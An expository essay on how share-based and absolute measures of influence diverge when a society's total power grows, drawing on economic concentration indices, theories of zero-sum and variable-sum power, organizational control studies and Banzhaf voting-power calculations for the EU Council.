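# Share-based and absolute measures of influence when a society's total power grows

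## Shares, levels and totals

A share-based measure of influence expresses what one party holds as a fraction of what all parties hold. Examples are a firm's share of a market, a political party's share of the seats in a parliament and a state's share of the world's steel output. The shares of all the parties sum to one. An absolute measure leaves the holding in its own units, such as seats, tonnes or dollars. Economists, political scientists and game theorists use both, often calling either one "power". The choice hardly matters while the total stays the same, because a party whose share rises also holds more, and somebody else holds less. When the total grows, a party can hold more than before and still have a smaller share.

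Suppose a group holds 50 of a society's 100 units of power, and some years later it holds 100 of 1,000. Its *level*, the number of units it holds, has doubled. Its *share*, the level divided by the society's total, has fallen from 50% to 10%. Whether the group has gained or lost influence depends on which measure is used.

Whether a group loses influence when it goes from holding 50 of 100 units to 100 of 1,000 depends on what the units do. Suppose they are seats in an assembly that decides by simple majority. With 50 of 100 seats, the group could block any proposal, since the other 50 seats fall one short of a majority. With 100 of 1,000, it has lost a great deal of influence, because the others can pass whatever they like over its objection and it needs 401 more seats to pass anything of its own. If each unit is instead enough grain to feed a family for a year, the group can feed 100 families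 where it used to feed 50, and the 900 units held by others don't reduce that number. Many resources are useful in both ways. Money, for example, buys bread, which a growing economy can produce more of, but it also buys seafront land, which remains just as scarce.

Artificial intelligence has made the question pressing, because it could multiply what a society can do while changing who does it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, an article about a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, describes a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which humans keep considerable wealth in absolute terms but steadily lose relative influence over the economy. The paper also proposes tracking AI's share of GDP.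 In that future, humanity would be in the position of the group with 100 units of 1,000. The scenario is hypothetical and nobody has measured it, but it is where choosing the wrong measure would matter most.

### What normalization throws away

One line of arithmetic connects the two measures:

level = share × total

In the example, the group's level of power was 0.5 × 100 = 50 at the start and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 at the end. Its share fell to a fifth of its starting value while the total grew tenfold, so its level doubled. When a group's share falls, its level still rises if the total grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks by. Here, the group would have ended up with less power than it started with only if its share had dropped below 5%.

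Shares always sum to one, so changes in shares must cancel out. The group's share fell by 40 percentage points, and everyone else's combined share rose by 40. In levels, the group gained 50 units and everyone else gained 850, which together equal the growth of the total. The shares alone make it look as if power was transferred from the group to everyone else, but no transfer took place.

*Normalization* means dividing each party's value by the sum of all values, which discards the size of the total. Shares of 10% and 90%, for example, fit holdings of 1 and 9 as well as they fit 100 and 900. Multiplying every holding by ten changes neither the shares nor any index built from them. Economists call this property scale invariance, and for some purposes they insist on it. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* lists it among four basic properties of an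 inequality measure, on the ground that inequality should be a purely relative concept, unchanged when all incomes double. That seems right for inequality, but it makes such an index misleading as a measure of what anyone is able to do.

Two scale-invariant indices come up often enough to need a definition:

- The Gini coefficient is the expected difference between two randomly drawn incomes, divided by twice the mean income.
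- The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares.

The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of a market in which four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 2,600, on a scale that ends at 10,000 for a single firm. If shares are written as fractions, the scale ends at one, as ProMarket (2024) notes, and the same market scores 0.26. The score would be the same if every firm's sales were ten times as large.

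Scale invariance applies only when all holdings grow in the same proportion. In the 50-unit case they grew unequally, so the Herfindahl index changes, and the direction depends on who holds the rest. If the other 50 units belonged to one rival, who now has 900, the index rises from 0.50 to 0.82. If they belonged to 50 people with one unit each, and 900 such people now hold the rest, it falls from 0.255 to about 0.011. The group's own level and share are the same in both versions, so its falling share doesn't show whether power has become more concentrated.

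Even the index measures only who holds what. *Concentration* of power, in the sense that matters for influence, is a change that leaves fewer parties able to decide outcomes, whatever happens to anyone's resources. A *rising tide* is growth in which every party's level rises and no party loses its ability to affect outcomes. The grain example is a rising tide if the other holders also gained. The assembly example is not, because the group lost its block, even though every level may have risen.

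### A power index made of shares

Normalization is useful because it removes units. It lets researchers combine quantities they can't add directly, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of soldiers, by averaging a state's share of each. The Correlates of War project, which compiles data for research on conflict between states, calculates its index of national capability this way. According to its *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the project takes six indicators (military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population), converts each state's figure into a share of the total for the international system, and averages the six shares. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes the result as the most commonly used measure of power in the study of conflict.

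Using levels would also cause problems. Correlates of War warns that each of the six indicators has peculiarities that limit comparison across time, and a tonne of steel may not have meant the same for a state's power in 1850 as it does now. Dividing by the year's total avoids some of these problems.

Kadera and Sorokin (2004), in *Measuring national power*, used mathematical proofs and data on the major powers to show that the index also goes wrong when the group of states under comparison changes. In a made-up case with two indicators, state A has 40 units of steel and 20 of troops, and state B has 20 of steel and 30 of troops. With only these two states in the system, A's average share is 53% and B's is 47%. Then a third state joins, with 140 units of steel and no troops. A's share of the steel drops from two thirds to 20% and B's from one third to 10%, while their troop shares stay the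 same. The averages are now 30% for A and 35% for B, so B ranks above A although neither state's steel or troops have changed.

Steel became plentiful elsewhere, so A's lead in steel counted for less in the average. Kadera and Sorokin call such reversals artificial power transitions, and they found that the index could also hide real ones. To fix this, they replace the ordinary average with a geometric mean. The totals then cancel out of any comparison between two states, and A stays ahead of B by the same factor, about 1.15, whichever other states join. They were concerned with changes in membership, but growth can produce the same false overtaking, for example if the third state had been there all along and built its steelworks in the meantime.

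### Holding resources and affecting outcomes

Everything so far counts what parties hold. Whether holdings amount to influence is a separate question, which political theorists have debated for decades. Brian Barry defined power as a person's ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the person wants. He distinguished this from luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his view in order to criticise the tradition that grew from it. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will see more outcomes it likes. On Barry's account, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

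The distinction matters for any case of growth, since people can benefit from decisions they had no part in, but it is harder to apply than it looks. The political scientist Keith Dowding extended it to argue that capitalists are often "systematically lucky", meaning that society's structure gives them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that business owners constrain elected politicians just by carrying on business, because a government's electoral prospects depend on how the owners behave. Not having to try may be a sign of great power. The objection looks sound to the extent that politicians would act differently if the owners' interests changed, which a record of past outcomes can't establish.

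Scholars also disagree about whether power can be measured by resources at all. The philosopher Peter Morriss calls the reduction of power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy if resources are measured relationally, because the power of money, for instance, depends on how money is distributed. If that is right, one can never measure power from a level of resources without knowing what others hold. The claim is convincing for money but less so for a full granary, which can feed people however much grain others have.

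### Weights, quotas and winning coalitions

The gap between resources and outcomes is clearest in voting bodies, because the rules fix exactly what each resource can do. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) begins with a council of three voters, labelled A, B and C here, who hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. These percentages are the voters' *weights*. The *quota* is the total weight a proposal needs to pass, in this case a simple majority. A *winning coalition* is any set of voters whose combined weight reaches the quota.

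Winning takes any two of the three voters, so the voter with 48% has no more ability to affect the result than the voter with 15%. A voter is *decisive* when changing that voter's choice would change the result, given how the others voted. Each of these three voters is decisive exactly when the other two disagree. The Banzhaf measure counts such cases to give each voter a number.

Raising the quota changes the picture without touching anyone's weight:

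| Coalition | Combined weight | More than 50 needed | 60 needed | 67 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 85 | wins | wins | wins |
| A and C | 63 | wins | wins | loses |
| B and C | 52 | wins | loses | loses |
| A, B and C | 100 | wins | wins | wins |

At a quota of 60, A belongs to every winning coalition and so has a veto. At 67, the council needs both A and B, and C's vote never makes a difference, although C has 15% of the votes at every quota. Napel also makes the converse point: weights of 49, 48 and 2 with a quota of 50, or weights of one each with a quota of two, produce the same winning coalitions as the original council. The list of winning coalitions describes what the voters can do, and many different sets of weights produce the same list.

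Multiplying the quota and all the weights by ten does not change which coalitions win. This scale invariance is not a distortion under majority rule, because the total has no bearing on who wins. But if the weights grow tenfold while the quota stays at just over 50, each voter can meet it alone, even C, whose weight is now 150. This would be useless as a rule for a council, because two voters could each pass a proposal that contradicts the other's, but it is a sensible description of three towns that have each become rich enough to build their own bridge.

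The analysis deliberately covers only what the rules make possible. Napel states that it takes an *a priori* view, which leaves out who agrees with whom, who is friends with whom and who argues well. Any of these may dominate in an actual vote.

### Power-to and power-over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long-standing division among theorists. Some define power as *power-over*, the ability to make others comply. Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone can carry out his own will in a social relationship despite resistance, and Robert Dahl defined it as getting another person to do what they would not otherwise do. Others define power as *power-to*, the ability to bring something about. Thomas Hobbes described it as a person's present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word "power"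 comes from French and Latin verbs meaning "to be able".

Levels correspond to power-to and shares to power-over in the grain example, but not in the assembly, where passing a motion is an exercise of power-to that depends on the group's share of the seats. Theorists also disagree about how separate power-to and power-over are. Some treat power-over as one ability among others, and so as a form of power-to. Pitkin held that the concepts are fundamentally different. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that they are two aspects of a single concept of social power, because abilities to act also depend on social relations.

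The philosopher Iris Marion Young would have rejected measuring power in units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that power is a relation that exists only in action, and that it is wrong to treat it as something people possess in larger or smaller amounts. She also thought that domination can persist where power is widely dispersed, in which case no index of concentration could measure it. Her objection doesn't apply to seats and grain, which people do hold and can count. But a claim that power has grown needs a total of power itself, which is much harder to defend against her objection than a total of the things people use to exercise it.

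## Whether power can grow in total

If a society's total power could never grow, shares would be the only measure needed. A party could gain power only by taking it from others, and the group that went from 50 of 100 units to 100 of 1,000 would have become richer while losing power. Theorists call power *zero-sum* if one party's gain always equals the losses of others, and *variable-sum* if the total can rise or fall. In *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, James Read (2012) finds the zero-sum view in Thucydides, some ancient Chinese philosophers and present-day international relations scholarship. He also cites Benedict Anderson, who found it in old Javanese culture, where people believed the amount of power in the universe was constant. Anderson thought the opposite idea probably didn't arise in Europe until the Industrial Revolution.

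The mercantilists, who made economic policy in early modern Europe, held that wealth was zero-sum too, so that a nation grew rich by impoverishing its trading partners. Robert Gilpin, a scholar of the realist school, which sees world politics mainly as a competition for power between states, thought only power was zero-sum. He wrote in 1975 that two states may both become richer, but if one gains power the other necessarily loses it.

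### The zero-sum argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Power is always power over someone.
2. Whoever is subject to power loses as much power as its holder gains.
3. Gains and losses therefore cancel, and the total stays fixed.

Whether power is always power over someone depends partly on how one defines it, and Thomas Hobbes defined it in two ways. In *Leviathan* it is any means to a future good, even a fishing net, and needn't involve anyone else. In *The Elements of Law* it is only the excess of one man's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. Read thinks Hobbes deliberately chose a definition free of conflict in *Leviathan* and then showed what happens when people pursue good things amid scarcity, with little trust and no law to protect them. If so, power becomes zero-sum because of those circumstances, and it may not be zero-sum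 once people have a working legal system.

Measuring power by Hobbes's "excess" also makes the total zero, by subtraction. If two rivals have strengths of 3 and 1, their excesses over each other are +2 and −2. If both arm until their strengths are 6 and 4, the excesses are still +2 and −2. The excesses sum to zero whatever the strengths are, so their sum can't be evidence about whether power has grown. The excess may well be what matters if the two go to war, but if they have to hold back a flood, what matters is their combined strength, which has grown from 4 to 10.

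The premise that the subject loses what the holder gains is weaker still. Dahl's definition of power-over requires only that A changes what B does, not that B loses anything. A good teacher has this kind of power over a pupil. Read shows how the definition became zero-sum when political scientists applied it to American cities in the 1960s and 1970s. They needed to know what B would otherwise have done, and they assumed that B would have followed B's own preferences or interests, so they could detect power only where B had acted against those preferences or interests. In 1974 Steven Lukes made the assumption part of his own definition, under which A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. In 2005 he replaced it with a definition under which power can affect people's interests for better or worse, and renamed the harmful kind "domination".

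Even when B does lose, B may not lose power, and the loss may not equal A's gain. A tenant whose landlord raises the rent loses money but may still be able to vote, sue and move out. A robber who breaks someone's leg to get a wallet gains much less than the victim loses. A and B can also gain power over each other at the same time, a point Read takes from the political scientist David Baldwin, who argued it in 1979. When two countries begin to trade, for example, each can put pressure on the other by threatening to stop. Hobbes's subtraction would hide the power that both have gained.

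Whether the total is fixed depends on whom one counts. Read's example is Machiavelli, who thought that the Senate and the people of Rome could gain power together, but only by conquering others. Total power then grows if one counts only the Romans, but may not if one includes the conquered.

### Parsons, Mills and the analogy with credit

The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that real power in the United States was becoming concentrated in a small, privileged and irresponsible class. In his review of the book, *The Distribution of Power in American Society* (1957), Talcott Parsons disputed both Mills's facts and his idea of power. According to Parsons, Mills thought of power only as one group's means of getting what it wants by preventing others from getting what they want. Parsons agreed that people compete over the division of power, as they do over wealth.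 But he defined power as the capacity to mobilize a society's resources for goals to which the public has committed itself, and he thought a society has to produce power, like wealth, before anyone can divide it.

The reference entry *collective and distributive power* summarizes a distinction between two kinds of power. Distributive power is the power of A over B, and it is zero-sum when the amount to be divided is fixed. Collective power is the power A and B have together, which they can increase by cooperating. For example, two villages that dam a river together can irrigate land that neither could have irrigated alone, though they may still disagree about who controls the sluice.

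In a second essay, published in 1963, Parsons explained how such growth might happen by comparing power with bank credit. Suppose depositors put $100 in a bank, which keeps $20 and lends out $80. The depositors still regard the $100 as theirs to spend, and the borrowers can spend $80, so people now have $180 to spend. This works as long as the depositors don't all ask for their money at once. In Parsons's analogy, citizens deposit trust. They commit to obeying laws and supporting policies they haven't yet seen, and the government can then take on tasks it couldn't manage if it had to bargain over each one or compel every act of compliance. Coercion stays in the background, as it does in banking, where courts make borrowers repay.

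The analogy covers losses and periods without growth as well as gains. A panic can destroy credit, and Parsons thought McCarthyism had done something similar to American government by undermining the trust it depended on. His main example of growth was the New Deal, when the government took on a larger role in the economy. When citizens and officials only carry out routine functions, nobody creates new power, so one party's gain is another's loss. The theory therefore treats zero-sum power as a special case, like an economy with no net investment.

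None of this refutes Mills. As Read notes, power could be variable-sum in general while a small group in America was still gaining it at everyone else's expense. Mills had made a claim about how power was distributed, and Parsons replied with a theory about its total amount. A theory of variable-sum power has to cover oligarchies and slave states as well as democracies, and Read regrets that Parsons combined his with a defence of one society.

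David Baldwin's *Money and Power* (1971) also objects to the analogy itself. Money is a resource, whereas purchasing power is a relation between a buyer and a seller. Robinson Crusoe could have had a chest full of coins, but he had no purchasing power until Friday arrived. By comparing power with money, Parsons treated power as a thing that people possess and use, although most theorists of the time had come to treat it as a relation. Baldwin suggests comparing political power with purchasing power instead. Total power could still grow under this comparison, since a country's purchasing power can grow too. But more soldiers, taxes or trust are evidence of greater resources, and don't by themselves show that people can get more done.

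Anthony Giddens replied in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968). Parsons had tried to correct what Giddens calls coercion theory, which treats power as domination by some over others. Giddens found Parsons's account at least as partisan, because Parsons dismissed most of the disputed points as minor or ignored them. Parsons assumed that a society shares certain values and goals, but Giddens thought the real issue was how those values arise and what keeps people agreed on them. If an elite shapes the goals that everyone then willingly pursues, the growth of power on behalf of shared goals may be growth in the elite's power, and Parsons's theory offers no way to tell the two apart.

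The sociologist Michael Mann accepted that people who cooperate can increase their joint power over third parties or over nature. He used this idea to reconstruct how the first states emerged around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere. These states had far more total power than the societies before them. But in Mann's reconstruction, which he admits is speculative, most of their inhabitants lost by the change because they had become tied to one place and one set of rulers and could no longer leave.

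Read accepts that Parsons explained how the power of a whole system can grow, and considers his theory the most fully developed case for variable-sum power. But Parsons never explained how that growth affects the power of individuals, classes or parties. Read compares him to an economist who can track GDP but has nothing to say about median household income. A share-based index has the opposite flaw, since it measures how power is divided but misses growth in the total.

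### Acting together and competing under rules

Hannah Arendt also rejected the view of power as domination, but for different reasons. She defined power as the ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group, never to an individual, and lasts only as long as the group stays together. For example, a crowd that refuses to leave a square has power until it goes home. Theorists often group her with Parsons, but Read argues that her concept treats power more as something present or absent than as a quantity, so it is little help in judging whether total power has risen or by how much. He values her concept because it includes the part citizens play in public life by acting and speaking as individuals, which Parsons neglected.

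Read is much harder on Arendt's claim that power and violence are opposites. She wrote that Vietnamese guerrillas defeated a vastly better armed American force because they were better organized, which she counted as a victory of power over violence. But the guerrillas also used violence effectively. Zero-sum theorists keep the word "power" for conflict and give cooperation another name, such as influence or exchange. Read thinks Arendt made the same mistake in reverse, by keeping the word for cooperation and excluding conflict.

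Rule-bound competition is Read's main evidence that conflict and cooperation belong together. When a party loses an election and hands over the government, it accepts a defeat that it might have resisted by force. It accepts the defeat because the rules protect its ability to act, and so its hope of winning later. These rules are hard to establish and easy to lose, and Read thinks that the rivals exercise power together in creating and keeping them, whereas on the zero-sum view only the contest counts as an exercise of power. He cites Mark Haugaard, who argued in 2010 that a democratic system therefore has more power in total than one in which losers stay subordinate for good.

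Whether rules increase total power depends on what counts as power. Suppose two parties compete for ten terms in an office that only one of them can hold at a time. There are ten terms to share whether one party seizes them all by force or each wins five, and rules can't increase that number. But rules do preserve the loser's ability to organize, criticize and run again, which a violent victor would probably destroy, so the total is higher only if that ability counts as power. There is good reason to count it, because a government that fears losing the next election will often change its policies to avoid defeat. Read adds that the argument fails where the same group loses every time. A permanent minority may have the right to vote and still have no prospect of affecting anything.

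Read also asks how widely a gain must spread to count as collective empowerment. Growth that goes to only a few people does not qualify. But he rejects the requirement that everyone gain, because it would rule out every reform that takes power from the privileged, such as the abolition of slavery. Abolition was not a rising tide as defined here, since slaveholders lost power, but it did not concentrate power either. A change may be better than the alternatives even if it is not a rising tide.

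### The total of liberty

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about freedom. Hillel Steiner argued that the total liberty in a society is constant, however people divide physical things among themselves. On his view, a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else makes it impossible. Every action requires physical things, including at least a place to stand, and whoever controls all the things an action requires is free to perform it. Control is exclusive, because if you can stop me from using a spade, I don't control it. Since the stock of matter and space is fixed, one person can gain control of a thing only if another loses it.

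Steiner's constant total depends largely on control being exclusive. The *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* includes the objection that two people can each have the same freedom in an ordinary sense. I am free to take a certain seat on a bus if nobody else is actually going to take it, even though somebody else could. While the seat stays empty, every passenger may have that freedom. Steiner doesn't count it, because he counts only freedoms that everyone who has them could exercise together, which philosophers call "compossible". The constant total is therefore largely a result of his concept of freedom, much as Hobbes's zero came entirely from subtraction.

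Ian Carter's approach in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) suggests another reply to Steiner. Carter measures a person's freedom by the combinations of actions open to that person, so owning two things adds more freedom than the sum of what each would add alone. For example, two people might have four tools between them, each of which its owner can use or leave idle. If one person owns all four, that person has 2⁴ = 16 combinations and the other has one, which is to use nothing, so the total is 17. If they own two tools each, they have 2² = 4 combinations apiece and the total is 8. A fixed stock of tools therefore doesn't imply a fixed total of freedom.

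The example is also a reason to be wary of totals. Total freedom is more than twice as large when one person owns everything, so anyone who judged the two societies by the total alone would prefer the one in which half the population can do nothing.

Steiner's measure can also miss growth in what people are able to do. People on a riverbank with no bridge can't cross, but nobody is preventing them, so in his sense they aren't unfree to cross. Building a bridge gives all of them a new ability but leaves their total liberty unchanged. His argument could therefore be correct about liberty without showing that the total of power-to is fixed.

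### Measuring total control in organizations

Most of this dispute has gone on without data, but Arnold Tannenbaum and his colleagues at the University of Michigan tried to measure total influence inside organizations. Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, defines control as any process by which a person or group intentionally affects what another will do. This is a form of power-over, the kind of power for which the zero-sum view looks strongest, so a finding that its total varies would count against that view.

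To draw a *control graph*, researchers ask members of an organization how much influence each rank has on what goes on there, usually on a five-point scale. They put the ranks along the horizontal axis, from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom, and each rank's average rating on the vertical axis. The average height of the curve is the total amount of control, and its slope shows how control is distributed. A steep fall from managers to workers means the organization is run from the top. Two curves can have the same slope at different heights, and normalization would remove that difference in height.

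Rensis Likert studied 31 departments of a large industrial service company. All did essentially the same work, and the company kept careful records of their productivity. Ordinary employees rated the influence of the department manager, the supervisors and the men. The ratings for all three ranks were higher in the most productive third of the departments than in the least productive third. Likert concluded that the successful managers had enlarged the "influence pie" by listening to their men.

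Mann and Hoffman compared two electrical power plants, one of them new and highly automated. Tannenbaum reports how the workers rated each rank, and the last two columns below convert those ratings into shares:

| Rank | Old plant, rating | New plant, rating | Old plant, share | New plant, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.64 | 3.12 | 27.4% | 28.1% |
| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 | 25.2% | 31.6% |
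| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 | 47.4% | 40.3% |

The average rating is 3.21 in the old plant and 3.70 in the new one. The men and the foremen clearly had more influence in the new plant. The front office seems to have lost seven percentage points to the foremen when measured by shares alone, but its rating was almost as high as in the old plant. This compares only two plants, however, and the questions differed by rank. Workers judged their own influence by how much say their foreman gave them and the front office's by its say in the whole plant, so adding the three ratings is rough at best.

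Other studies pointed the same way. Among 40 insurance agencies, all three ranks of agent had more influence in the 20 with high sales than in the other 20. *Control in Organizations* also reports on more than 100 local branches of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization. Judges in the national office rated the branches' effectiveness. Members had more control in the effective branches than in the ineffective ones, and leaders had no less. Tannenbaum's original article on the Leagues, *Control and Effectiveness in a Voluntary Organization* (1961), is more reserved, saying that the data at least partially support the expected link between effectiveness and the height and slope of the curve. A later study of 656 salesmen in 36 branch offices, *Control, performance, and satisfaction*, again found high total control in the most effective offices.

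The strength of the relationship is hard to judge because Tannenbaum's 1962 survey compares high performers with low performers and gives no correlation coefficients. Among 30 car dealerships in the survey, total control had no relationship to sales growth or other signs of success. Tannenbaum suggests that salesmen who compete with one another need less coordination, which is plausible, but he offered this explanation after seeing the result.

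A more basic objection is that the ratings may not measure control at all. People who work in a successful department might describe everybody in it as influential, in which case productivity would be raising the ratings, rather than control raising productivity. *Personal Correlates of Organization Control* (1979) gives this objection some support. In questionnaires from 464 underwriters and managers at a large insurance company, how much control people perceived depended on their own rank and their feelings about their work environment, so a control graph may reflect morale as well as influence.

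An experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers change who controls what. In a large clerical organization, about 200 clerks received authority over matters such as work assignments, vacation schedules and overtime, which their superiors had decided before. The clerks then reported having more control themselves but did not report a corresponding fall in the control of their supervisors and managers. Their morale and productivity rose. Productivity also rose in a contrasting group whose control the researchers had reduced, although morale and loyalty fell there. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that total perceived control can grow, but poor evidence that such growth makes organizations productive, at least in the short run.

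Tannenbaum also noticed that in an organization with high total control, members influence others more, but others influence them just as much or more. In the most effective of four labor unions he studied, members had a lot of say and also behaved more uniformly. Subtracting the control each member was subject to from the control each exercised would give a total of zero for the group, as it did for Hobbes's rivals. Yet this union could stand up to the company's management, while the least effective of the four could not.

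### What can grow for everyone

The studies don't explain how every rank could have more say over the same matter. Suppose a department has one machine and must run it either by day or by night. The manager wants nights and the workers want days. However much they listen to each other, one side will lose, and anything that makes the workers more likely to get their way makes the manager less likely to. The same department might also learn to repair the machine without waiting for head office and to take on orders it used to refuse. Those are gains in power-to, and everyone in the department can have them without anyone losing an ability.

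Power-to can grow for everyone at once, but power over the same decision cannot if the parties want different outcomes and "power" means getting one's way. This limit does not apply to every measure of influence over a decision. For example, the sum of all voters' chances of being decisive varies with the voting rule.

Growth can remove the conflict by making the decision unnecessary. A department that can afford a second machine can run one by day and the other by night, if it has the staff. But a country would still have only one supreme command of its army if it became ten times as rich.

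## The Banzhaf measure with and without normalization

If seven people switch from unanimity to simple majority, each of them becomes more likely to change the result. Somebody still loses each vote on which they disagree, but over many votes, majority rule leaves more people on the winning side on average. The unnormalized Banzhaf measure can rise for every voter at once, but the normalized index can't, because its values always sum to one.

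### Counting decisive votes

To find a voter's unnormalized Banzhaf measure, written ψ (the Greek letter psi), list every way the other voters could divide between yes and no. Then count the divisions in which this voter's choice would change the result. With n voters in all, the others can divide in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so

ψ = (divisions of the others in which the voter is decisive) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

If all the others vote by tossing fair coins, every division is equally likely, and ψ is the probability that the voter is decisive. The normalized index, written β (beta), is the voter's ψ divided by the sum of all voters' ψ.

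The seven-voter example comes from Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*. The other six voters can divide in 64 ways. Under unanimity, the seventh is decisive only when all six vote yes, so ψ is 1/64. Under simple majority, the seventh is decisive when the six split three against three. That can happen in 20 ways, so ψ is 20/64, or 5/16. The normalized index is 1/7 for every voter under both rules, although each voter is 20 times as likely to be decisive under simple majority. Machover compares this with two populations of the same size whose members hold the same shares of wealth, but one population is much richer.

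The geneticist Lionel Penrose invented the measure in 1946, starting from how often a voter ends up on the winning side. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, illustrate his reasoning with the Council of Ministers, where the governments of what is now the European Union vote on its laws. In 1958 France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17. France is on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible divisions, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32. But Luxembourg's vote never matters. All the other weights are even numbers, so the others can never have exactly 11 votes between them. Luxembourg gets its way half the time by luck alone, in Barry's sense of the word. Penrose removed the luck by doubling the probability of success and subtracting one:

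ψ = 2 × (probability of being on the winning side) − 1

This gives France 5/16, Belgium 3/16 and Luxembourg zero, which are also their probabilities of being decisive.

The American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented the idea in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work. He wanted only to compare one voter's power with another's under the same rule, and shares are enough for that. Felsenthal and Machover warn that shares are unreliable for comparing voters under different rules, or even the same voter before and after a change of rule.

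### The total, and the power to start or stop

The sum of all voters' ψ is the *sensitivity* of the rule. It equals the average number of decisive voters when everyone votes at random. With seven voters and majority rule, a vote of four to three makes all four on the winning side decisive, and any wider margin makes nobody decisive. A four-to-three result occurs in 70 of the 128 possible divisions, so the sensitivity is 4 × 70/128, or about 2.19. Under unanimity it is 7/64, or about 0.11.

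In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed three further measures:

- The *power of a collectivity to act* is the fraction of all possible divisions in which a proposal passes.
- A voter's *power to prevent action* is the probability that the voter is decisive, given that the proposal passes. In those cases the voter could have stopped it.
- A voter's *power to initiate action* is the probability that the voter is decisive, given that the proposal fails. In those cases the voter could have carried it.

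If A is the power of the collectivity to act, the measures are related as follows:

ψ = 2 × A × (power to prevent) = 2 × (1 − A) × (power to initiate)

The table applies all of them to seven voters, and adds a rule under which one voter decides alone.

| Measure | Unanimity | Simple majority | One voter decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalized measure, ψ | 1/64 each | 5/16 each | 1 for that voter, 0 for the rest |
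| Normalized index, β | 1/7 each | 1/7 each | 1 for that voter, 0 for the rest |
| Sensitivity | 0.11 | 2.19 | 1 |
| Power of the collectivity to act | 1/128 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Power to prevent | 1 each | 5/16 each | 1 for that voter, 0 for the rest |
| Power to initiate | 1/127 each | 5/16 each | 1 for that voter, 0 for the rest |

When the group moves from unanimity to majority rule, each voter's power to initiate action rises from almost nothing to 5/16, but each also loses a veto. A voter who mostly fears what the others might do would rather keep unanimity, an attitude Machover calls "the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome". ψ rises because it gives equal weight to the power to initiate action and the power to block it. Whether the change benefits every voter therefore depends on how much they valued the veto.

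The two totals in the table are poor guides to how power is divided. Sensitivity is about nine times as high when one voter decides everything as it is under unanimity, where all seven have a veto. The power of the collectivity to act is the same under majority rule as when one voter decides everything. Sensitivity can also rise while every existing member loses power. In a group of three that decides by majority, each member has a ψ of 1/2 and the sensitivity is 1.5. If four more people join, the sensitivity rises to 2.19, but the ψ of each original member falls to 5/16. As with the owner of four tools in Carter's account of freedom, one has to look at each person's level as well as the total.

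Normalization also hid Coleman's contribution for years. He had two measures for voters, one of the ability to start something and one of the ability to stop it. Under any one rule, each is ψ multiplied by a constant, so dividing by the total turns both into the Banzhaf index and removes the difference between them. Felsenthal and Machover recount that colleagues soon noticed this and concluded that Coleman had mostly repeated Banzhaf's work.

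The Shapley–Shubik index of 1954, the main rival to Banzhaf's, has no absolute form if it is read as a share of a prize. On this reading, the winners of a vote divide something of fixed value, such as the posts in a coalition government, and the index estimates the fraction each voter can expect. The voting rule determines the fractions, but the size of the prize depends on what the vote is about. Three equal voters can each expect a third of the prize under both unanimity and majority rule, whereas the absolute Banzhaf measure, ψ, gives each of them 1/4 under unanimity and 1/2 under majority rule. Coleman objected that most votes settle whether a group will take some action, not how to divide a prize. The consequences then fall on everyone, including those who voted against the action.

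### The Council of the European Union

The Council adopts much of its legislation by *qualified majority*, a threshold well above half. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, set new weights for the 15 members of the time, ranging from four votes for Luxembourg to 29 each for Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy. A proposal needed 169 of the 237 votes. The treaty also let any member insist that the governments in favour represent at least 62% of the EU's population. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, calculated each member's power without this clause and with it, assuming in the second case that some member would always invoke it.

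| Member | ψ, weights only | ψ, with clause | Share, weights only | Share, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.1214 | 0.1223 | 11.92% | 12.11% |
| UK, France and Italy, each | 0.1214 | 0.1211 | 11.92% | 11.99% |
| Luxembourg | 0.0207 | 0.0198 | 2.03% | 1.96% |
| Sum for all 15 members | 1.0184 | 1.0101 | 100% | 100% |

The United Kingdom, France and Italy each gained share but lost absolute power. The clause changes the result in only 15 of the 32,768 possible divisions. In each of these, Germany votes against, and the governments in favour have the required 169 votes but represent less than 62% of the population. Under the weights alone, the proposal would pass and every government in favour would be decisive, because losing any one of them would bring the total below 169. The clause makes the proposal fail, so the decisive governments are instead those against, any one of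 which could carry the proposal by changing sides.

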